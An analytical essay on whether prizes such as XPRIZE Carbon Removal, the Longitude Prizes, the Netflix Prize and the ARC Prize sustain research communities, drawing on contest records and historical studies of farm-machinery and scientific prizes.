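The Musk Foundation funded the largest XPRIZE completed so far, a $100 million contest for ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air or the oceans. It ran from 2021 to April 2025, and 1,334 teams registered. The purse included $5 million for students, $15 million for early demonstrations and $80 million for finalists. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize for spreading crushed basalt on fields in India, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide as it weathers. Three other companies, NetZero, Vaulted Deep and UNDO, won $28 million between them.

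Far fewer than 1,334 teams participated seriously. In 2022 a commentary on the climate website illuminem reported that 287 of the first 1,133 entrants were eligible to compete, and that judges shortlisted 60 for the fifteen early awards of $1 million.

A year after the final award, XPRIZE (2026) published figures on the contestants. More than half of the registered teams had started after the prize was announced, and dozens were running pilot projects or selling their services. Contestants had raised $3.3 billion in capital during and after the contest. The 136 teams that XPRIZE considers its best had removed 243,552 tonnes of carbon dioxide and sold credits for about 9.5 million tonnes.

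The teams had delivered less than 3% of what they had sold, because buyers such as Microsoft and Google had ordered most of it for future years. Such contracts help a young company find investors, but to survive it still has to deliver, often at a lower cost than it can manage today. XPRIZE acknowledges that carbon markets were facing "headwinds" in 2026 and that the industry needs stronger demand. The field is also vulnerable because it relies on a few corporate buyers.

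XPRIZE also credits the contest with helping to turn carbon removal from "a conceptual field" into one that investors take seriously. This understates what already existed. By spring 2022, about 40 companies had already sold carbon removal, according to illuminem, and nearly half of them were selling biochar, a charcoal that stores carbon in soil. Other money arrived at the same time. In 2022 a group of technology companies promised to buy $925 million of carbon removal by 2030, and the American government increased its tax credits for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The prize probably enlarged the field, perhaps considerably, but it is too early to say whether the new companies will last.

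### The new Longitude Prizes

In 2014, the British public chose antibiotic resistance as the subject of a new £10 million Longitude Prize, named after the rewards of 1714. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics before they know whether an infection is bacterial or which drug will work, and this overuse helps resistant bacteria to spread. The organisers, now called Challenge Works, wanted a cheap, quick test that could guide the decision at the patient's first visit. They expected the contest to last about five years, but it took almost ten.

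More than 250 teams took part. In June 2024 the Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won £8 million for a urinary tract infection test that shows within 15 minutes whether a sample contains bacteria, and within 45 minutes which antibiotics can stop them. The device photographs bacteria in tiny channels to show whether they grow when exposed to each drug.

The winner is very likely to survive, but the prize had little to do with that. Astrego grew out of research at Uppsala University in 2017, and Sysmex, a large Japanese diagnostics company, bought it two years before the award. Sysmex was already selling the test in Europe. The other teams, particularly those that were new to the subject in 2014, would be a better guide to whether the prize created a lasting community. Many of them also had other support, as American health agencies ran a $20 million contest for similar tests between 2016 and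 2020 and several funders were giving grants for work on resistance. The five-year test can't be applied until 2029, and even then the prize's share of the credit will be hard to work out.

Challenge Works has changed its design since then. The antibiotics prize kept £8 million of its £10 million for the winner. The Longitude Prize on Dementia, which funded technology to help people live independently, set aside £3.42 million of its £4.42 million for earlier stages. Twenty-four teams received £80,000 each, and five finalists received a further £300,000 each. A £7.5 million prize for research on motor neurone disease, which began in 2025, keeps only £1 million for the final winner. The two newer contests resemble a grant programme that drops the weakest projects at each stage. They should lose fewer teams for lack of cash, which was the complaint of teams that left the car contest, but both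 are too recent to show whether their teams stay in the field.

### What XPRIZE counts as impact

XPRIZE keeps in touch with former contestants, which few sponsors do. Its alumni network offers introductions to investors, publicity and cheaper conference tickets. XPRIZE says that promising work can stall after a contest because teams lack capital, credibility or access to decision-makers.

XPRIZE's published figures on its alumni are much less informative than they look. *Return on The Impossible* (2026) puts the "social and economic impact" of XPRIZE's contests at $32 billion, or $62 for every dollar invested, which implies an investment of about $516 million. It also reports that competing teams have received $12.83 billion in capital. A year earlier, XPRIZE's *We're in the Business of Breakthroughs* (2025) put the impact at $31 billion and the capital at $7.6 billion. The capital total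 therefore rose by more than $5 billion in a year, while the impact total rose by only $1 billion.

A third publication, XPRIZE's *From Competition to Impact* (2026), makes the increase harder to interpret. It reports that alumni teams raised $2.6 billion in 2025, about half of the rise in the capital total. The rest presumably came from teams in current contests, from alumni outside the network, or from money raised in earlier years that XPRIZE had not counted before.

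Money raised is also an odd measure of success. Investors provide it in the hope of a return, so a company that raises $200 million and then fails adds as much to the total as one that thrives. For Carbon Removal, XPRIZE divides the $3.3 billion that contestants raised by the $100 million purse and calls the result a 33-fold return. The purse excludes the cost of running the contest, and the $3.3 billion includes whatever the companies would have raised without the prize.

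The $2.6 billion covers only teams that were "active in our network". The network has 730 teams from 27 competitions, while Carbon Removal alone registered 1,334, so it excludes most of those who signed up for an XPRIZE, though some of them did little more than fill in a form. The total could also be the same whether all 730 teams were doing well or ten were doing very well and the rest had stopped work. To judge whether a community lasted, one would need to know how many of the teams that seriously competed in, say, 2010 were still working on the problem in 2015 and 2020.

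XPRIZE's choice of news is similarly flattering. In June 2025 it listed an item about how ispace would transform lunar missions, two weeks after the company's second lander crashed.

XPRIZE's comparisons over time have a different weakness. XPRIZE reports that Carbon Removal teams filed patents at almost ten times their previous rate and that the average investment in them grew by 464%. But more than half of these teams did not exist before the prize, and a company that started in 2022 could not have filed any patents in 2019. Their numbers would have risen steeply even if the prize had not changed how they worked. The rest of the industry was also growing, and investors may have backed the strongest companies, which were also the most likely to do well in the contest. XPRIZE is more careful about research spending, citing $300 million "that may not have occurred otherwise", which is reasonable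 wording but not an estimate of what would have happened without the prize.

A fairer comparison seems feasible. Many biochar companies did not enter, as illuminem pointed out in 2022, and a researcher could match them with similar companies that did. The judges shortlisted 60 teams for the early awards and paid 15, so researchers could also use XPRIZE's records to compare the teams that narrowly won with those that narrowly missed out. This would measure how the $1 million and the publicity affected teams that were already competing, but not how many of the 60 would have worked on carbon removal without the contest.

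## Participation records: the Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

XPRIZE's totals don't show whether the same people kept working on a problem. Leaderboard prizes leave better evidence because their websites log every entry with its team, date and score, whereas a team that drops out of a road race may leave only a name on an application form. If winners also have to release their code, outsiders can check which teams returned the next year and whose methods they borrowed.

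The logs end with the contest, so they don't show what entrants did afterwards. Teams can also be hard to trace because they can change their names or members. The Netflix Prize ended in 2009, long enough ago to judge what lasted. The ARC Prize is still running, but researchers can follow people and methods from one yearly round to the next.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then mostly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 customers, with the names removed, and withheld other ratings to test the predictions.

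Netflix scored entries by their root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual number of stars for each hidden rating. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. Cinematch scored 0.9525, which put the target at 0.8572, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star that took teams almost three years to achieve.

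Netflix also offered $50,000 a year for progress, on condition that the winners published their methods. BellKor, a team from the telephone company AT&T, won the first of these payments in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%. Teams took nearly two more years to close the remaining gap, and did so largely by merging. Different methods make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions partly cancels these out, so a rival with an unusual approach was often more useful as a partner. BellKor joined an Austrian team in 2008 and a Canadian one in 2009, and the combined group passed 10% that June. Many of the other leading teams merged into The Ensemble during the 30 days left for final entries. The two groups tied on the hidden test, and BellKor's group won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

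By Netflix's count, 41,305 teams registered and 5,169 submitted a valid entry, about one in eight.

Of the contest's methods, researchers kept matrix factorisation, which a contestant writing as Simon Funk described on a blog two months into the contest. It gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. One number in a film's list might correspond to how violent the film is, and the matching number in a customer's list to how much that customer likes violence. To predict a rating, the computer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It begins with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the known ratings. The idea predated the contest, but the contest showed how well it worked on a large dataset, and it became a standard technique in the field.

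Two Netflix engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that Netflix used two methods from the 2007 progress prize but had never adopted the final winning system. The extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, and by then the company was streaming films and could see what people watched.

Netflix announced a sequel in 2009, with data that would include customers' ages, genders and postcodes. But Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas had already shown that someone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates could often find that person's whole record in the supposedly anonymous first dataset. A customer sued, the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns about privacy, and Netflix cancelled the sequel in March 2010.

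Recommender research easily survived the cancellation. Its main conference, RecSys, began in 2007 and still meets every year, and online shops and streaming companies pay for much of the work. But the prize enlarged a field that had existed since the early 1990s, and the growth of online shopping would have attracted more researchers to it anyway. The prize also drew a lot of effort into predicting star ratings, which turned out to matter less to companies than choosing what to put at the top of the screen.

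### ARC puzzles

The ARC Prize has no customers waiting for its results. It grew out of a set of puzzles that François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Chollet uses the term for a system that can learn new skills efficiently, which is different from having many skills already. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A made-up puzzle of this kind, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell, might look like this:

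```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 5    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     2 0 0 -> 0 0 0     4 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0     0 0 0    2 0 0     0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least two rules, turning the grid upside down or letting the coloured cell fall to the bottom. The second example rules out flipping the grid, because that would have left the middle row in place. So both coloured cells in the test fall, and the bottom row of the answer is 4 0 5. Real grids can be up to 30 by 30, and every puzzle has a different rule.

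People find the ARC puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97% and 98%. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles because it could only draw on patterns from its training, and none of those matched the puzzles' new rules.

Chollet and his colleagues have since replaced the test twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score depends on how many moves an agent needs compared with people. An agent that needs twice as many gets a quarter of the credit, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*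 (2026).

### Contest rules that make entries reusable

Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has run the contest every year on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions. Teams upload programs, and Kaggle runs them offline on hidden puzzles so that an entry can't send the puzzles to a commercial model such as ChatGPT or leak them to anyone else.

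Kaggle also limits computing power. In 2024 each entry could use one graphics processor for 12 hours, about $10 worth of computing. The 2026 limit for ARC-AGI-2 was four processors for 12 hours, according to *ARCANA* (2026), a paper on one system built to those rules. Entries for ARC-AGI-3 could use one processor for nine hours.

To win money in the ARC Prize, teams must release their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The 2026 rules require them to do this before they receive their official score on the private test. Separate awards go to papers, regardless of how well their systems scored. In 2024 and 2025 the best paper won $50,000, twice the award for the top score.

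A program that fits within ARC Prize's computing limits should run for anyone who can rent the same few processors, unlike the code released after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In 2026, for instance, Case and Danger ran the previous year's winning program together with their own and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Both programs fitted within the limit because theirs needed so little computing.

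In 2024 a team called MindsAI reached 55.5%, the highest score of the year, but gave up the prize rather than publish its code, as the contest's open-source rule required. ARC Prize (2024) conceded that its incentives were "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups. In 2025 MindsAI published its code and took third place.

### Team numbers from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Test | Teams | Papers | Best prize-winning score |
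|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | – | 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 47 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 90 | 24% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 | 708 | 91.25% and 72.56% |

The 2020 contest was an ordinary Kaggle competition. Lab42, a Swiss non-profit laboratory, ran two smaller contests called ARCathons in 2022 and 2023. The 2026 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the results of 4 December.

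Prize money explains little of the growth in teams between the first two rows. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a purse of $20,000 for 2020 and $1.1 million for 2024. Only 57% more teams took part in 2024, although the purse was 55 times as large. Even that increase may owe little to the money, because Kaggle also gives its users medals and a public ranking, and it had far more users in 2024 than in 2020.

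The 2025 figure is also hard to explain by the grand prize alone. Teams needed 85% to win it, and according to McGovern's *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the previous year's methods scored in the low single digits on the new puzzles at the start of the contest. Few entrants can have expected to win. ARC Prize listed awards totaling $137,500 in each of 2024 and 2025, a small fraction of the advertised purse, yet slightly more teams entered in 2025.

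The 2026 total of 8,466 teams covers two Kaggle competitions, so it is not directly comparable with the 2025 total. The strongest teams entered both, and others probably did too. Even if every team had entered both and Faisal's total counted each of them twice, there would have been 4,233 different teams, nearly three times as many as in 2025. The newcomers were not noticeably less active. Teams made about 12 entries each on average in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, though a few very active teams could have raised the average while many others entered only once.

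Several things changed at the same time. The purse rose to $2 million, the games were new, free language models had become much better at reasoning, and the contest was easier to enter. When ARC Prize (2026) announced a mid-contest award in June, it told newcomers that the quickest way to start was to copy a template or one of the winning entries. The second and third prizes that month went to teams that had built on the official template. Copying spreads methods quickly, but it also means a team on the leaderboard may have done only an afternoon's work.

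The number of papers grew even faster than the number of teams, from 90 to 708. This increase is less convincing evidence of a growing research community than it would have been in 2024, because by 2026 AI could help write the code, run the experiments and draft the text, so a paper took less human effort. Counting the papers that other researchers later use would be more informative.

### Teams that came back

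Four of the five score prizes in 2025 went to teams connected to the previous year's leaders. The winning team, NVARC, came from the chipmaker NVIDIA and included Jean-François Puget, who had won a runner-up award for a paper in 2024. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second. MindsAI, which had the highest score in 2024, came third. Guillermo Barbadillo, who works alone, fell from second to fifth. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists one other winner, Lonnie, who had not won a prize in 2024.

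MindsAI goes back further. Two of its members, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, had competed in the ARCathons, and the team held the record of 33% at the end of 2023. In 2025 it appeared on ARC Prize's high-score list as "MindsAI @ Tufa Labs", after the research company it was working with. Tufa Labs won the June award in 2026, and in December it won the ARC-AGI-3 contest and came second on ARC-AGI-2. A group with links to MindsAI has therefore been near the top in four consecutive years. But a leaderboard name doesn't show who was on the team, so the people who won in 2026 may not be the ones who competed in 2023.

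Start-ups were another reason people stayed. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded companies that had changed their plans in 2024 to work on the puzzles, and Chollet and Knoop later founded one of their own, Ndea. Some of these companies can pay people to work on the problem between contests, but they may also keep more of their work secret. Giotto.ai led the 2025 high-score list with 27.08%, three points more than the eventual winner. It was not among the prizewinners, all of whom had to publish their code.

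All this evidence concerns teams near the top, which had the best reasons to return. DARPA counted the returning teams among all its 2005 applicants. A similar count should be possible for all 1,430 teams of 2024, by matching the account names on Kaggle's public lists with the following year's. The share of teams that returned would be a far better measure of whether contestants stayed than the growth in team numbers.

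### From program search to test-time training

The winning program in the 2020 contest used brute force. It had a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid or filling a shape, and tried huge numbers of combinations until one reproduced all the examples. It solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. Over the next few years Michael Hodel, who took part in the ARCathons, and others improved the libraries, but progress was slow because the number of combinations grows very fast as programs get longer.

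In 2023 Cole and Osman tried another approach, test-time training. An ordinary neural network stops learning before anyone uses it. Theirs continued to learn during the test, from the examples in each puzzle:

1. The program takes a model that has already practised on many similar puzzles.
2. It multiplies the few examples in the new puzzle, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.
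3. It trains the model briefly on those examples, which produces a version specialised in that one puzzle.
4. The specialised model predicts the missing grid.

In 2024, the ARChitects added a way to choose between answers. They presented the same puzzle in several altered forms and preferred the answer that stayed the same when they undid the changes. Their entry solved 53.5% of the puzzles, while no system that predicted the grids directly, without learning during the test, had scored above 11%. MindsAI had not published its version, so other teams had to develop their own. Some of their practice puzzles came from Hodel's publicly released generator, which could produce endless variations on the public puzzles.

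Chollet and colleagues credit Cole and Osman with the first use of test-time training on ARC and the 2024 contest with making it popular, which seems fair. Cole and Osman developed it while the prize was $100,000, and Yu Sun and colleagues had published a form of it for image recognition in 2020, so the idea predates the million-dollar prize. The larger contest attracted dozens of teams willing to try it, and its rules required the best of them to publish working code.

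In 2025, NVARC started from the ARChitects' code and added a large collection of artificial puzzles. It also used parts of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The paper on that model won the year's top paper award, and McGovern adapted the model for another entry. ARC Prize's rules thus allowed methods to pass between competitors within a single contest, as well as from one year to the next.

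*ARCANA* is a good example of how the field looked to a newcomer in 2026. It compares its system with six others, all of which had won an ARC Prize award for a score or a paper in 2024 or 2025. Researchers who try to beat each other's results are doing much of what a research community does, even if they never meet.

The best entries of 2026 are less closely related to earlier ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It runs a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a free language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a set of programming agents. These agents write and test programs that might solve the puzzle, and another agent checks and revises their answers. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, the agents record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out.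 The model's internal settings don't change while it plays, so this is not test-time training.

Tufa Labs, whose June winner also plays by writing and running code, similarly found that hand-designed tools made the model worse. It attributed its gains to image input and better underlying models. ARC Prize's *Results* support the point about models. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, outside the contest and its computing limits, compared with 24% for the 2025 winner. Much of the progress between the two contests therefore came from a company that was not trying to win the prize. Contestants still had to fit large models onto a few processors and get them to work together, and Frieder concludes that many separate choices mattered.

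The 2020 ARC contest shows how much entrants can lose by working separately. The winner solved only 20 of the 100 hidden puzzles, while all the teams combined solved 49. Netflix's contestants would have merged their teams. ARC teams that merged would have had to choose between conflicting answers, because there is no sensible way to average two grids, but they could presumably have done so. No single entry solved half the puzzles until 2024.

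### AI companies and near-perfect scores

Large AI companies began using the puzzles soon after the first ARC Prize. At the end of 2024, OpenAI tested an early version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, with excellent results. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all reported ARC scores when they released new models, according to ARC Prize (2025). These companies were not eligible for the prize because their models run over the internet and their code is private.

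The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In July OpenAI, puzzled by the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, reran the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up had discarded the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and that the score tripled once the model could keep that reasoning and compress long histories. In August NVIDIA (2026) used additional software to raise the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the public games from 30% to 100%. Puget was a co-author, so at least one contestant had continued working on the same kind of problem in a company's own research.

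The companies' models had nearly perfect scores by November. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at most a few points behind. Each company's model used software suited to it for these results. When all the models used the same standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 led on ARC-AGI-3 with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Faisal.

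Contestants can score well on ARC-AGI-3 with little computing power. In September, a single run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 and scored 62.7% with the standard set-up (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Three months later, Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, using one processor for nine hours. The scores come from different hidden games, so they are only roughly comparable.

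Some of the companies' progress may come from practice on the puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 in 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the right colour for each number without being told the code. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training, but could not tell whether Google had included them deliberately or how much they helped. They now think hidden puzzles need to differ more from the published ones.

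The companies spend their own money on the problem even though they have no chance of winning the prize, which meets part of the criterion for a lasting community. But they mainly want a respected way to compare their models, and the benchmark stops providing one once several models score close to 100%. The same could happen to AI safety contests that depend on a benchmark.

### A field or a crowd?

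Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the first ARC grand prize in December 2026 with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 (EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026)). Three other teams passed 85%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed, and the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

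This history can be read as showing that a research field now exists that outlasts each version of its test. The strongest evidence comes from before 2024. There was no contest in 2021, the ARCathons were small, and scores rose only from 20% to 33%, yet Cole, Osman, Hodel and a few others kept working and publishing tools. ARC Prize thanked them for helping newcomers learn quickly in 2024. Several of them then stayed through the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, when their methods suddenly scored close to zero and they could reasonably have given up.

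The other reading is that the sponsor keeps drawing people in with prize money. There has been a new prize every year since 2022, so whether contestants would continue without one has never been tested. The foundation has deliberately replaced each test as AI caught up with it, so there was always something left to win. A researcher who enters every year may be devoted to the problem or may simply like competitions, and the log would look the same in either case.

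Both readings are probably right about different people. Perhaps a few dozen researchers have worked on the puzzles for years and use each other's code. For the thousands of other teams, the record contains little more than a name and a score. The core researchers have enlarged an existing field, since others were already studying how machines can write programs and learn from a few examples. The other teams could leave as quickly as they joined, and the five-year period has not begun because the ARC Prize is still running.

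Work on older tests gives an early indication of whether research continues after a prize ends. ARC-AGI-1 has had no score prize since 2024, and the leading models have almost solved it. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* nonetheless describes a small network, the third in a series of experiments, that learned to solve 44% of the public test puzzles after an hour and a half of training on one graphics processor. Vakde says the aim is to find out how few examples a machine needs to learn from, and by that measure ARC-AGI-1 is still unsolved. If many others keep using ARC-AGI-2 in this way after 2026, there will be much stronger evidence that the field will last.

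## Statistical studies: patents and research topics after prizes

A contest's records can show which participants came back, but not how many people would have worked on the problem without the prize. A few researchers have compared fields or people that had a prize with similar ones that did not. However, they mostly counted patents or papers, and the largest study is about recognition prizes.

### Many prizes, few studies

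*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), a review by Rethink Priorities, uses McKinsey's catalogue of 219 prizes worth at least $100,000 each to measure the growth of large prizes. Between 1970 and 2007, when the catalogue's figures end, the total cash on offer grew exponentially, mainly because of inducement prizes. Sponsors had launched more than 60 of the 219 prizes since 2000. Recognition prizes have multiplied too. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule screened about 2,700 of them for *The “Missing Nobels”* and found that half of the 99 most prestigious were created after 1980. But together those 99 pay out only about $64 million a year, less than the purse of XPRIZE Carbon Removal.

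Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that tried to establish whether inducement prizes cause more innovation, and it covers English farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Besides the lack of comparison groups, they give two reasons why there are so few studies, both from Sigurdson's thesis. Economists have mainly modelled prizes as a replacement for patents, but XPRIZE winners can have both, so the theory offers little to test on an XPRIZE. Contests also differ so much that a result about one kind may not apply to another.

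A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* listed sixteen economics papers that the review had left out, but the review team replied that these looked mostly theoretical. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, also found little evidence when it compiled a dataset of prizes. It asked whether each prize had wider consequences, such as more interest in the relevant industry, but did not have time to answer every question for every prize.

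Four studies in the Rethink Priorities review have both a comparison group and an outcome with some bearing on research communities.

| Prizes | Compared with | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contests for farm machinery in England | The same type of machine in years with fewer prizes | Entries and patents | 1839 to 1939 |
| Competitions in Japan | Distant prefectures without prizes | Patents | Up to 1911 |
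| 405 scientific recognition prizes | Similar topics without a prize | Papers, citations and scientists | Ten years after each prize |
| DARPA's 2005 road race | Similar researchers who did not enter | Co-authors | Ten years after the race |

### Medals, money and farm machinery

The Royal Agricultural Society of England held contests for farm machinery at its yearly shows. It published a list of prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines, sometimes on working farms. For *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas collected the records of 98 shows, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. Inventors could patent what they entered, so the economists matched the entries by hand with a database of more than 900,000 British patents.

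The study sorted the inventions into twelve types and tested whether, within each type, more people entered and inventors took out more patents in years when the society offered more. This method accounts for some types of machine always attracting more inventors than others, but it doesn't rule out that the society put its prizes wherever invention was already active.

The most useful years are therefore 1856 to 1872, when the society followed a fixed rotation. It offered prizes for tillage and drainage equipment one year, for machines that cultivated and harvested crops the next, and for machines that prepared crops for market or cattle feed the third. It had set this order in 1855, so a burst of progress in harvesters could not have caused a prize for harvesters.

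The prizes attracted entries. Over the whole century, doubling the prize money for a type of machine was associated with 7% more entries, and each extra medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. Doubling the number of prizes was associated with 23% more entries, while a higher average value was associated with slightly fewer.

The effect on patents was much weaker. Over the whole century, Brunt and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of either money or medals from zero. They found an effect only in the rotation years, when doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents and an extra medal with 8% more. An extra medal was associated with 18% more patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a rough sign of value, but this result weakened once the economists controlled for the prize money offered at the same time.

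Oddly, the effect appears only in those years. If the society had otherwise favoured active areas, the results for the full century should have been too high, but they are close to zero. Perhaps the rotation helped because it gave inventors more notice. The society may also have put its other prizes where British machines lagged, as it did with harvesters, and fewer people may already have been patenting in those areas. Either explanation is compatible with a real effect, but the evidence for it comes from sixteen shows at most.

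Gold medals had the largest estimated effect on entries, an increase of 53% over the century and 144% in the rotation years. The society announced only sixteen of them, and both estimates shrank when the economists added cash prizes to the calculation, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the sale price of a single machine. (Kudymowa and colleagues describe this as a third of the development cost, which would have made the prizes far more generous than they were.) Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winners did not recover their expenses. A medal, however, was excellent advertising for a company with machines to sell. It would presumably do less for a researcher with nothing to sell, unless employers or funders took notice.

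Of the 705 people who entered the farm-machinery contests between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered at least twice, and 359 of those stayed with the type of machine they had started with. This is better retention than DARPA had after its first road race, but the farm-machinery contests took place every year, and many entrants already made their living in the trade.

The extra patents may also overstate the increase in invention. Showing a machine in public exposed it to copying, so inventors had more reason to patent it, and some may have held an invention back until its turn in the rotation. The economists acknowledge both possibilities. They also found more patents among inventors who never entered the contests, for whom a gold medal was associated with 36% more renewed patents. They suggest that inventors everywhere learned from the list of prizes which problems were worth solving. If so, the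 prizes drew in people who were not competing for them, and a field needs such people to last after its prize ends.

Some of these inventors may simply have switched from one kind of farm machine to another. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas concluded in their working paper that such switching could not explain the increase, but in the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they conceded that it explained part of the increase.

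The society also let inventors inspect the machines of larger manufacturers and printed detailed reports on the trials, both of which could help a community to form. It later cut back the contests because they cost so much, from a peak of 28 awards in 1850 to between five and ten a year after 1870. Brunt and colleagues could have used that decline to test whether inventors carried on without prizes, but they looked for an effect only in the year of each show.

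Nicholas's study of Japan, *Hybrid Innovation in Meiji, Japan* (2013), has a similar limit. It covers the years after the country introduced patents in 1885. By 1911, organisers had given out 1.2 million prizes, mostly without cash, at 8,503 competitions. That is about 140 prizes per competition, so many must have been more like certificates than major awards. Nicholas found that prizes strongly increased patenting, especially in less developed prefectures, and that technical knowledge spread to neighbouring prefectures but not to distant ones without prizes.

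Kudymowa and colleagues give the Japanese result little weight because the estimates are imprecise. Competitions plausibly taught people most where technical news travelled slowly. Researchers who can download each other's code have less to learn this way. Patent counts, in Japan as in England, do not measure whether anyone was still working on the problem five years later.

### Khan's case against prizes

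Khan is much more critical of prizes in the same period and cites a Victorian critic, Samuel Sidney, who spent ten years studying them. Sidney argued in 1862 that prizes encouraged machines that were "no better than toys", and that the rich usually won because an inventor might have to spend hundreds of pounds to win ten. He thought even the Royal Agricultural Society had failed to produce truly significant inventions.

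The society's records partly contradict him. Brunt and colleagues found that they included 63% of the farm inventions a later economist listed as important. The prizes may not have caused these inventions, but the shows evidently included important work, not just toys. Established manufacturers also complained in the 1850s that the contests encouraged too much competition from newcomers, which suggests that wealthy entrants did not always win.

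Khan also looked well beyond a single society, at a sample of more than 400 important British inventors. Fewer than 40% had received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of receiving one, while technical training made no significant difference. These awards include honours of every kind, so the findings are better evidence of committees' prejudices than of how contests with a measured target work.

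Sponsors also chose their subjects poorly. France's Society for the Encouragement of National Industry gave 9.3% of its prize money to sugar and sugar beet and 1.2% to locomotives. By 1820 it had paid out 41.6% of what it had offered, in some cases because nobody entered. Khan accepts that an unclaimed prize can be a sign of careful judging. But when a sponsor refuses to pay an entrant who has met the conditions, inventors are less likely to trust the next offer.

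The Royal Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions. Khan matched several thousand awards with patent records and found that, because of this rule, people with valuable ideas took out patents while those with minor ones applied for prizes. Samuel Clegg, for instance, patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal for a small improvement on it.

Kudymowa and colleagues accept most of this history but doubt that it counts against modern prizes, because these rarely make inventors choose between a prize and a patent. Khan objects that inventors who get both are paid twice for the same work. Kudymowa and colleagues also argue that losing teams keep what they learned and can sell what they built, so not all their spending is wasted. Both agree that prizes may be useful where there is no market, as with medicines for tropical diseases.

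The Royal Agricultural Society's prizes support the reviewers' view, since the society allowed patents, tested the machines and got better results. Burton and Nicholas also concluded that patents and prizes worked well together in the search for longitude. Khan's evidence counts more against prizes that exclude patents or let well-connected judges decide than against prizes in general.

The debate over patents versus prizes is less relevant to research communities than Khan's complaint that contestants keep their work secret, because a patent is worth little if nobody will pay for the solution. The Royal Agricultural Society reduced the secrecy problem by printing reports on its trials.

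### Scientific topics after a prize

The largest study counts scientists as well as their output. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 topics, about four per award, so some were probably not what the committee had meant to honour.

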